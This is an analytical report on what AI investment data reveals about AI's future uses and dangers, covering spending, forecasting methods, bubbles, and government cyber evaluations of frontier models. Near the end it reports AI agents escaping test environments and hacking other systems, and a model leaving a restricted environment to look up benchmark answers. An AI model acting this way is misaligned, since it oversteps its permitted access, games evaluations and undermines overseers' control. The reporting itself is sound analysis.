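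Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said the money would help it build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could master many fields as well as human experts. It hoped such AI would help with climate change, healthcare and education. According to later press reports, Microsoft invested another $2 billion before 2023. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, and said the money would fund research into reliable and controllable AI.

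The two companies' announced funding up to the end of 2021 comes to about $1.25 billion, or 0.5 per cent of the AI Index's five-year total. Even with all of Microsoft's later $2 billion, they would have received less than a fifth of what went into self-driving vehicles. The largest omission from these figures is Google's internal spending. Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google did not need to raise outside money for that work.

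Backers therefore foresaw that general AI might matter a great deal, but they said little about writing, tutoring or office work when they stated their purposes. But more specific uses appeared before ChatGPT. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model for almost any task that involved English text, and in 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of Copilot, an assistant that writes code. As with search advertising during the dot-com boom, the important use already existed on a small scale. A forecaster in 2021 could have learned more about AI's use in coding from Copilot than from the investment totals.

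### Graphics chips

Language models also benefited from money spent on video games. *Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) notes that the video-game industry spurred the development of graphics chips, which companies in other sectors later used for general computing. Drawing a game scene means doing the same simple calculation for many pixels at once, and training a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) involves similar repetition. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train the image-recognition system that convinced much of the field that neural networks worked.

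Accounts from Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics chips, show how far their main use shifted. In the year to January 2016, gaming brought in 56 per cent of its revenue and data centres 7 per cent. In the year to January 2025, data centres brought in 88 per cent, mostly because of AI. Using the 2016 split between data centres and everything else to predict the 2025 split gives a log loss of about 2.4, worse than the 0.69 from assuming an even split. Gaming revenue still roughly quadrupled over the period, much as mines kept buying more steam engines after factories had overtaken them.

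Nvidia deserves some credit for foresight, because from 2006 it developed software that let scientists use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation, several years before most AI researchers wanted to. But it could afford this because millions of people were buying the chips to play games, and those purchases would not appear in any record of AI investment from that period.

### Was research a better early sign?

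Klinger and colleagues show what AI researchers were working on shortly before language models took off. They sorted about 131,000 computer science papers from a large online archive and identified about 15,000 on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Deep learning made up 3 per cent of papers before 2012 and 15 per cent afterwards. Its share grew in almost every field of computer science, and its papers tended to be among the most cited in each.

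Anyone who read the paper in 2018 would have had good reason to think that deep learning was a general-purpose technology, but the paper was much less useful for predicting how it would be used. Deep learning papers were concentrated in computer vision and in general fields such as machine learning, and language was not among the leading fields. A forecaster would probably have picked face recognition and self-driving cars, as investors did. Even vision's prominence depended on how researchers classified papers, since an earlier study had treated computer vision as separate from deep learning.

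Job advertisements were a slightly better guide to how AI is used now. According to the 2022 edition of the AI Index, 0.13 per cent of American job postings in 2021 asked for skills in language processing, 0.10 per cent for image recognition and 0.06 per cent for autonomous driving. Employers mentioned language about twice as often as self-driving, although self-driving had received over twice as much investment. The comparison is loose, because a car company can spend billions with a fairly small staff, and by 2021 investors had begun to put more money into language.

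Surveys of firms predicted current AI use no better than the research map did. McKinsey's 2020 survey, which the 2021 AI Index reproduces, found that the AI capabilities companies adopted most often were computer vision, the automation of routine office processes, and a mixed group of other machine learning methods.

### How should language models be classified?

Early investors score poorly only if we count language models as one use. Dhar (2023) argues in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that this is a mistake, because these models turned AI from a set of applications into a general-purpose technology. An older AI system might learn to predict pneumonia from one hospital's records and fail at the hospital next door. Models like GPT-3 learn from huge amounts of text and can then do many tasks that nobody explicitly trained them for, including writing code.

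On that view, language models are infrastructure and should be excluded from the test, as infrastructure was in the earlier cases. That leaves only medicine, vehicles and facial recognition, where the result is unclear because drug discovery is unfinished and nobody has comparable revenue figures. Investors also look more sensible about infrastructure in general, since data management, cloud computing and semiconductors received about 16 per cent of the investment in 2017–21, though little of that went to companies that built language models.

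A third method would divide language models by what people do with them, so that tutoring counts as education and medical questions count as medicine. By this method, investors would have partly anticipated the use in medicine. Education would still look underfunded, because it received 3.4 per cent of the five-year money, while tutoring accounts for about 10 per cent of ChatGPT messages. None of the 2022 edition's 25 areas is specifically for writing or programming. If their early share was zero, the log score is infinite, but some of the money listed under other areas probably paid for programmers' tools. The 2021 edition had an area for open-source software and computing, which would have included part of that money.

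The claim that investors neglected language depends on these choices, but the delay in self-driving cars and the small amount that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised by the end of 2021 do not. In 2021 Microsoft agreed to buy Nuance, a speech-recognition company with many hospital customers, for $19.8 billion, more than twice all the private investment under the language heading in 2017–21. But the AI Index describes Nuance as a healthcare company and records its sale separately, as an acquisition.

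## What can a forecaster learn from AI spending in 2026?

Private investors put about $240 billion into AI companies between 2017 and 2021. Five technology companies were on course to spend more than three times that on capital projects in 2026 alone, much of it on data centres and the computers inside them. This spending shows that the companies expect a great deal from AI. It is a much weaker guide to what people will use AI for, because the same computers can run almost any application.

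### Where the money is going

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of the future spending promised by five companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total and Meta for more than $800 billion. Future leases, some of them 30 years long, make up $1.3 trillion, and other orders make up $1.9 trillion. The companies report these commitments in different ways, and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

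Much of this spending is hard to see in company accounts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies, including Nvidia, had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that were not on their balance sheets, in addition to $770 billion of debts and leases that were.

Capital spending is easier to compare from year to year. In a Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the five companies' total at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' cash from operations for the first time. Fortune reported that by October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Adding these sums to the $3 trillion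 of commitments would count some purchases twice.

Venture money is only a little more informative. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, cite the AI Index's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, and note that funding has become concentrated in a few model developers and infrastructure providers. Infrastructure received more than two-fifths of the OECD's venture total for 2025, and that money is as hard to assign to a particular use as the money for model developers.

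AI companies divide their computing power between research experiments, training the models they release, and serving users, but rarely publish the split. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and training, mostly experiments rather than the final training of released models, and about $2 billion went to serving users. The split may have changed a good deal since. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that about 70 per cent of a new campus's capacity would go to training, in order to estimate equipment costs. A forecaster could learn little about uses even from an exact split, because training prepares a model for all of its uses at once.

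### Why data centres reveal little about uses

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure, and $5.6 billion for computers and related equipment. Building one is a firm bet on AI, because current AI racks can draw well over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an older data centre often drew 5 to 10. The bet isn't tied to any particular use of AI, since the same rack can help write software and translate documents.

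A data center's location gives a small clue about how it will be used. Companies can train models far from their users, wherever power is cheap, but they often need to serve users from nearby because people want quick replies. A site near a large city is therefore some evidence that the owner plans to serve users, though it doesn't show whether those users want tutoring or code.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, makes this more exact. Suppose a forecaster thinks drug design and software are equally likely to become AI's most valuable use, so the odds are 1 to 1. After seeing some evidence E, the forecaster should revise the odds:

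new odds = old odds × P(E | drug design) / P(E | software)

Here P(E | drug design) is the probability of seeing E if drug design is going to win, and P(E | software) is the same for software. The numbers that follow are invented. If a company would build a large data centre with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, however much the data centre costs.

Now suppose the company builds an automated chemistry laboratory, which is little use for writing software. If it has a 0.6 probability of doing so when drug design will become the main use, and 0.2 when software will, the laboratory shifts the odds from even to 3 to 1 in favour of drug design. The probability of drug design rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A $100 million laboratory can therefore be better evidence about uses than a $40 billion data centre.

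The ratio for a data centre may not be exactly 1. Building an app takes far more computing than writing a short explanation, so very heavy spending is somewhat more likely if AI's main uses will need a lot of computing. That might help a forecaster choose between software and short written answers, but not between software and drug design, because both need a lot of computing.

A ratio of 3 may also favour the laboratory too much. Street railway track and RCA's transoceanic antennas were highly specialised, yet other uses of electricity and radio overtook the ones they were built for. Specialised capital shows clearly what its owners expected, but how much it should change the odds depends on how often such owners have been right.

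Copying weakens the evidence further. Suppose a second company builds a similar laboratory. If it decided independently, the odds would rise from 3:1 to 9:1. But if there was an 80 per cent chance that it would copy the first company, the probability of a second laboratory is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.92, if drug design is going to win, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.84, if software is. The ratio is only about 1.1, so the odds rise to just 3.3:1.

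### How the build-out compares with the railways

In Van Nieuwerburgh's central scenario, the United States invests $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the paper puts American railway investment at an average of 2.24 per cent from 1870 to 1890 and telecommunications at 1.10 per cent from 1996 to 2003. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put AI lower, at 2.8 per cent, and gave 1.1 per cent for electrification and 1.6 per cent for the interstate highways.

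Differences in what the figures include make the comparison with railways less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that he had assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes the nearest equivalent, computers and related equipment, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Without them, the AI figure would fall to about 1.15 per cent, roughly half the railway figure.

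Most of the AI spending is also still projected. The scenario averages nearly $1.3 trillion a year, well above what the five companies expect to spend in 2026. It assumes developers will never finish about 43 per cent of the capacity in the model.

Investment can swing far from its long-run average. Advisor Perspectives (2025) used Ulmer's data to show that American railway investment averaged 2.4 per cent of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s. It approached 6 per cent near the start of that period, then fell to 0.3 per cent in the depression after the panic of 1893. The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book on the railway boom of the 1870s, finds the resemblance to AI frightening (*The AI spending boom terrifies me*, 2026).

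The size of the spending is some evidence of what companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. In the paper's model, the spending makes sense if a boom would multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* contrasts this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, built up from individual tasks, that AI will add only about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade.

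An estimate based on investment is only as reliable as the investors' judgement, and railway shareholders in 1846 also had high expectations. Wachter and Wachter treat AI as a single sector, so their result would be the same whether the boom came from software or medicine. Acemoglu's approach is better for predicting how AI will be used because he has to specify which tasks it will do.

### Prices are a separate question

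AI companies could be overpriced even if investors are right about what AI is for. Dot-com investors lost heavily on online shops, yet online retail became enormous. Wang and Chen propose a test for an AI bubble. They define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify, and measure it as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of an estimated fundamental value. If a share sells for $150 and an analyst thinks it is worth $100, the estimated excess is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the analyst has missed some future profits and the share is really worth $150, the true excess is zero.

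Because such estimates are unreliable, Wang and Chen would combine evidence of five kinds:

- How much of each company's business depends on AI.
- How its price compares with its estimated fundamental value.
- Whether prices are growing explosively. One statistical test looks across many overlapping periods for prices that tend to rise faster the higher they get. Another method fits a curve that speeds up and oscillates more and more quickly, a pattern that some researchers associate with coming crashes.
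- Whether hype, measured by things like news coverage, web searches and new share issues, is growing faster than profits.
- Whether the infrastructure can pay for itself.

For the investment to pay off, a company's yearly AI revenue should at least cover its running costs, the return its investors require, and the cost of its equipment spread over the equipment's useful life. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. For illustration, assume it costs $2 billion a year to run and investors require a 10 per cent return. If everything on the campus lasts five years, it needs revenue of $14.3 billion a year (2 + 4.1 + 8.2). If everything lasts ten years, it needs $10.2 billion. The equipment's useful life therefore matters a great deal to an investor, but it doesn't matter whether the revenue comes from tutoring or coding.

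As of May 2026, Wang and Chen judge AI to be "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They are most suspicious of the valuations of private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. They find the most support for the large infrastructure companies, such as Nvidia, which had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter. They base this judgment on existing evidence, and though they explain how to run statistical tests, they leave that work to later researchers.

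Nvidia's revenue may also be weaker evidence than it seems. About $75 billion of it came from data centres, and much of that probably came from the capital spending of companies whose own returns are still uncertain. Wang and Chen list this circularity as something to test.

A company can build too much even if its share price is reasonable. EconoFact distinguishes financial bubbles from overbuilding, in which companies race to capture a market and end up with far more capacity than anyone currently needs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is more hopeful. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, he likened the AI build-out to the early years of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught up. Exodus also built data centres ahead of demand, and it went bankrupt in 2001.

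A crash could still affect which uses succeed. After the telecommunications bust, cheap fibre helped later services such as streaming video. AI computers become obsolete much sooner than fibre, so only the buildings and power connections, about a third of the original investment, would probably still be useful for an application that takes fifteen years to develop. Debt also makes it harder to wait for slow uses to develop. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from paying for AI investment out of cash flow to borrowing for it.

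### A procedure for forecasting uses

Spending data can still help predict AI's uses when combined with evidence about users. Experience with earlier technologies suggests the following steps.

1. Choose the uses, the outcome and the date in advance. A forecast might give the probability that each of several uses will earn the most revenue in 2031. The date matters because the leading use can change, as it did when goods overtook passengers on British railways.
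2. Separate infrastructure from dedicated capital. Data centres, chips and general models are evidence about AI as a whole. Only capital that would lose most of its value elsewhere, such as a fleet of driverless taxis, should count towards a particular use.
3. Discount money that follows fashion. An investor with relevant engineering experience, as Sony had with video recorders, deserves more weight than one who arrives after prices have doubled.
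4. Look for people who keep using AI for the same purpose and pay a price that covers its cost. Sales below cost misled the backers of both eToys and nuclear reactors.
5. Track the cost of each use. Chips and factory motors both spread much faster once chips and electricity became cheap. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) include AI's capabilities and costs among the indicators they have compiled from public sources for following the build-out.
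6. Check whether users are reorganising their own work. As Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out, the greatest benefits of electricity did not arise solely within the electricity industry. A company that retrains its staff around AI is giving stronger evidence than one that buys a few subscriptions.
7. Write down the probabilities and score them when the date arrives.

The table illustrates this for three uses, again with invented numbers. Each entry is the relative likelihood of the evidence if that use is going to win. The forecaster starts with equal probabilities, multiplies the entries in each row, and divides each product by the sum of the products, 15.

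| | Dedicated capital | Repeat use | Falling cost | Users reorganising | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 60% |
| Tutoring | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Drug design | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 20% |

If software earns the most in 2031, the log score is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, which beats the 1.10 for an even three-way split. If tutoring or drug design does, the score is 1.61, worse than an even split. One result could easily be luck, so the forecaster would need to make many forecasts to learn whether the method works.

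Multiplying the entries assumes that each sign adds new information. But the signs overlap, because lower costs encourage repeat use and companies that reorganise around AI are bound to use it repeatedly. So the final probabilities should usually be closer to an even split than the table suggests.

### Is AI too flexible for these comparisons?

Steam engines and electric motors may be poor guides to AI because software is much easier to redirect. A factory owner had to replace shafts and rearrange machines to get the most out of electricity, whereas a company can offer an existing language model for a new purpose within days. AI coding tools give this view some support. They went from Copilot's preview to billions of dollars in annual revenue in about five years, while electric motors took about three decades to go from a negligible share of American factory power to more than half.

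If AI is this flexible, spending on it is an even worse guide to its uses, since owners can easily move their computers and models to whatever turns out to be profitable. Evidence from users becomes more valuable because it arrives sooner, so a forecaster could update every few months instead of waiting a decade.

AI might also speed up the search for uses, for example by letting a hospital clerk or a shop owner build a program without hiring a programmer. That would ease the lack of shared knowledge between industries that Bresnahan described. In the earlier example of his formula, the firm needed more than a 20 per cent chance of finding a suitable partner invention, so it would go ahead if AI raised that chance from 10 to 30 per cent.

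But a faster search would also give forecasters more uses to choose from. Splitting probability evenly among 4 uses gives a log score of 1.39, while splitting it among 40 gives 3.69. Useful ideas might reach the market sooner but be harder to identify in advance.

So far the economy as a whole has changed more slowly than the software. The Federal Reserve's economists found limited signs of broad change in American output and employment by July 2026, with the real effects concentrated in certain areas. Wang and Chen cite surveys in which many companies use AI but have trouble turning pilot projects into large gains. Some delays have little to do with computing. For example, a drug found with AI must still go through years of clinical trials.

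The objection is therefore strongest for uses like coding, where one person can try a tool, check the result and switch the same day. It is much weaker for uses that depend on regulators, new buildings or the cooperation of a whole organisation. So a forecaster could set a horizon of a year or two for software tools and ten years or more for medicine. Measuring how long each new ability takes to gain regular, paying users would show whether the delays are getting shorter.

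## Can investment data show which AI capabilities will be dangerous?

Regular, paying users are a good sign that a use of AI will last. But some abilities that matter for safety, such as breaking into other people's computer networks, bring in little declared revenue. They can also be by-product capabilities, meaning ones that appear through general training or work on another goal. Records that sort investment by its stated purpose will miss these capabilities, because they list the spending under another purpose.

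### What developers say they are paying for

AI companies are clearly spending money to make models better at software engineering. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made its October 2026 model by greatly increasing the post-training of an existing model, Kimi K3. Post-training is the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The practice covered hundreds of fields, and Moonshot lists coding first among the improvements.

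Companies are also funding work to automate AI research. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. This ability matters for safety because AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress in every other ability, including ones nobody is trying to build. Spending data is a poorer guide to this work than Altman's announcement was, because companies do most of it on their own computers and include the cost in general research budgets.

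Hacking skill is the clearest by-product of training for other abilities, at least at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A model that is better at repairing software flaws is usually better at exploiting them too.

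Anthropic says only that it did not set out to develop this ability. The model could still have known something about security beforehand, because its training text probably included many descriptions of software flaws, and ordinary programming practice involves finding bugs.

A capability that began as a by-product can also attract direct funding once people notice it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Microsoft has built a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Anthropic offered $100 million worth of free use of Mythos Preview to organisations that would look for flaws in their own software. Companies are now funding cyber ability directly, mostly for defence, but they started after general training had already produced it.

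### How general skill became hacking skill

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Until April 2025 no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level exercises, but a year later Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

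Those exercises test single skills, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never captured it.

A fairly small rise in general reliability can cause a large jump on a test like this. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and succeeds at each with probability q, so its chance of finishing is q^32. Raising q from 90 to 98 per cent raises that chance from about 3 to about 52 per cent. A real model can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative. Better planning and fewer coding mistakes would raise q for a long office task as well as for an attack, so developers who pay for reliable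 software work are also paying for much of what an attacker needs.

If that is right, other developers' models should have improved at hacking as they improved at coding, and OpenAI's did. Its GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete an AISI attack simulation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI wrote that more gains could follow quickly *if* cyber skill was a by-product of general progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* omits that condition and presents the link as an established trend.

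AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
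| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

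AISI tested the models on a network that nobody was defending, with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. The results therefore measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. They also can't show whether the ability was a by-product, because OpenAI may have trained the Astra models on security tasks. If it did, some of the gain was an intended result of funded work.

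### What happened when Moonshot removed the hacking material

Moonshot has come closest to testing how much hacking ability depends on deliberate training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the texts and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, and did not want a free download to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

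Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts and tested both in-house on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

Without the cuts, the score rose by 57.2 points. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. That fraction somewhat understates their effect, because scores have little room to rise near 100 per cent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which allows for the ceiling, they removed about 27 per cent of the gain, so most of the improvement remained on either measure.

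This is good evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking ability without using the hacking material the developer knows how to remove. It is weaker evidence that the remaining gain came from practice at coding. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot may also have missed some relevant material, since a model can learn much the same thing from a routine bug report as from a hacking guide. To separate the causes, Moonshot would have to train a third version with the hacking material but without the extra practice in other fields. If that version scored close to 33 per cent, general practice would explain most of the gain.

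Moonshot's result also doesn't show that filtering is pointless. A filter applied from the first day of training might remove much more, or it might damage the coding skills that customers want.

### Cryptography and biology

Cryptography is a less certain example of a by-product. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

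Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they deliberately test for this ability to give defenders time to act. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether general mathematical reasoning was enough or whether the models had been trained to attack ciphers. Because the two companies reached this result separately, it is less likely to be an accident of one company's training, but both might have trained their models for it.

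Investment records gave no specific warning of these discoveries, but someone who followed published research would have had a few months' notice that models were becoming useful for this work. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* had reported in the summer of 2026 that an Anthropic team was using Claude to break cryptographic algorithms. That notice would not have extended to which ciphers were at risk.

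In biology, by contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of biology tasks. In this randomised trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with leading AI models of mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. About 5 per cent completed the tasks with AI and 7 per cent without. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models were also more than a year older than the ones that captured Zero Energy, so the result is weak evidence about what newer models could do.

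AISI tested what a model could do alone on a computer, while Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helped a person with physical work. A beginner with perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample. General progress in AI will probably spread faster to dangerous tasks done entirely on a computer than to those that require manual skill or special equipment. If so, forecasters can't use the rise in AI's hacking ability to predict when it will become dangerous in biology.

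### Which signs give the earliest warning?

Total investment gives the longest notice, because companies order data centres years before they train the models that will run in them. Anyone who saw that spending could expect more capable models, and therefore some new dangers. Investment broken down by use is much less helpful. By the end of 2021 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised comparatively little, none of it for hacking, so a forecast based on investment shares would have given hacking a probability near zero.

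Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers know the figure roughly before training begins, and regulators already use it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But the figure doesn't show whether the risk is an attack on power stations or a dangerous pathogen. It also omits the computing used to run the model. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens could probably have got better performance from the same model.

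Broad capability indices, which combine a model's scores on many tests, are available only after training. They were a good guide to hacking ability in the case of Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many general benchmarks as its hacking ability improved.

Kimi K3's scores on popular benchmarks were a poor guide to its cyber ability. The model came close to leading American models on those benchmarks in July 2026, according to The Decoder, but trailed them by a wide margin when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI jointly tested its cyber ability. The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. A model that learned mainly by imitating answers might match the original model on common tasks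 without gaining abilities, such as cyber ability, that the original developed as by-products of its training.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of the opposite error. It scored 61.2 per cent on Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, only about five points above K3, but its hacking score rose by nearly 48 points even after the cuts. The tests have different scales, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but someone who saw only the coding result would be unlikely to have guessed the hacking result. General scores can therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate hacking ability.

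Direct tests are the best way to find by-products, if someone has thought of the danger and built a test for it. Even then, the tests may cover only part of the danger. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting known weaknesses. Most of those benchmarks measure that ability, so they provide much less evidence about whether the model can find new weaknesses, which an attacker also needs to do.

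The main drawback of direct tests is that they come late. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, about a week before OpenAI launched it. Trends across many models can give more notice. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even that projection. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second, so a defender who planned around the first would have had much less time than expected.

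Partial scores also give earlier notice than a pass or fail. No model before Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 had been getting halfway through it. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the published results went from no successes to success in every completed attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used graded tasks and found a less abrupt change between the same two generations of models. The success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

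A developer can warn earlier than outsiders because it can test a model before anyone else has it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results later supported that rating. But outsiders get this kind of warning only if the developer chooses to publish it.

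Investment data can still help testers decide what to look for. A forecaster who knows that developers are spending heavily on coding can list the harmful tasks that need the same skills and ask for tests of them before the next models arrive. Zero Energy took five months to build, so a few months' notice is valuable. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who saw spending on mathematics would have asked for tests of cryptography. This approach is less reliable when a harmful task also needs skills that nobody is paying to improve, as in the biology trial.

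### Does money predict where AI gets access?

The harm an AI model can do depends on its capabilities, but also on who can use it, which systems it can reach, and what it may do there without human approval. Investment might predict these other factors better than it predicts capabilities, because a company that pays for AI agents usually wants to give them real work.

Private investment in 2017–21 predicted some of the areas where AI would gain authority, but not all. Investors put a lot of money into self-driving vehicles and a smaller sum into face recognition, and AI now has some authority over people in both areas. Waymo's cars make their own decisions on city streets, and police and border officials use face recognition. Medicine received more than the other two combined, but AI has gained less authority there so far, since a drug found with AI must still pass the usual trials before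 doctors can prescribe it. No investment category was specifically for programming, now one of the largest areas of AI authority, where coding agents read and change the software of many companies. Four cases are too few to support a broader conclusion.

Customer spending is a better sign of which AI capabilities will be dangerous than investment in developers. Anthropic's revenue from Claude Code, for instance, comes from people who have mostly given it access to their own code. But the amount they spend doesn't show how much freedom they allow it. Two companies may pay for the same subscription, with one checking every change an agent proposes and the other letting it alter a working system overnight.

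Developers can also keep a capable model away from most paying customers. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. Apple, Google and Microsoft received access, as did the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic chose organisations that could repair important software, and its $100 million in credits followed from that choice. A forecaster tracking investment would have learned about the access only when Anthropic announced it.

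Such limits are much harder to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro or stop its users from retraining it. Joint British and American tests found that the older K3 would help with attacks without objecting. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on AISI's cyber tests, and AISI later measured a narrower gap, though it warned that open models might take longer to repeat the recent jumps. Still, testing the best restricted model directly gives some notice of what anyone, including people who have never invested in AI, may be able to download about a year later.

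AI agents have sometimes gained access that nobody meant to give them. In August 2026, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for leaving a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. No customer had paid for these agents to enter those systems, so even perfect records of who was buying AI and for what purpose would have given no warning.

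## Does early investment show who will end up with power?

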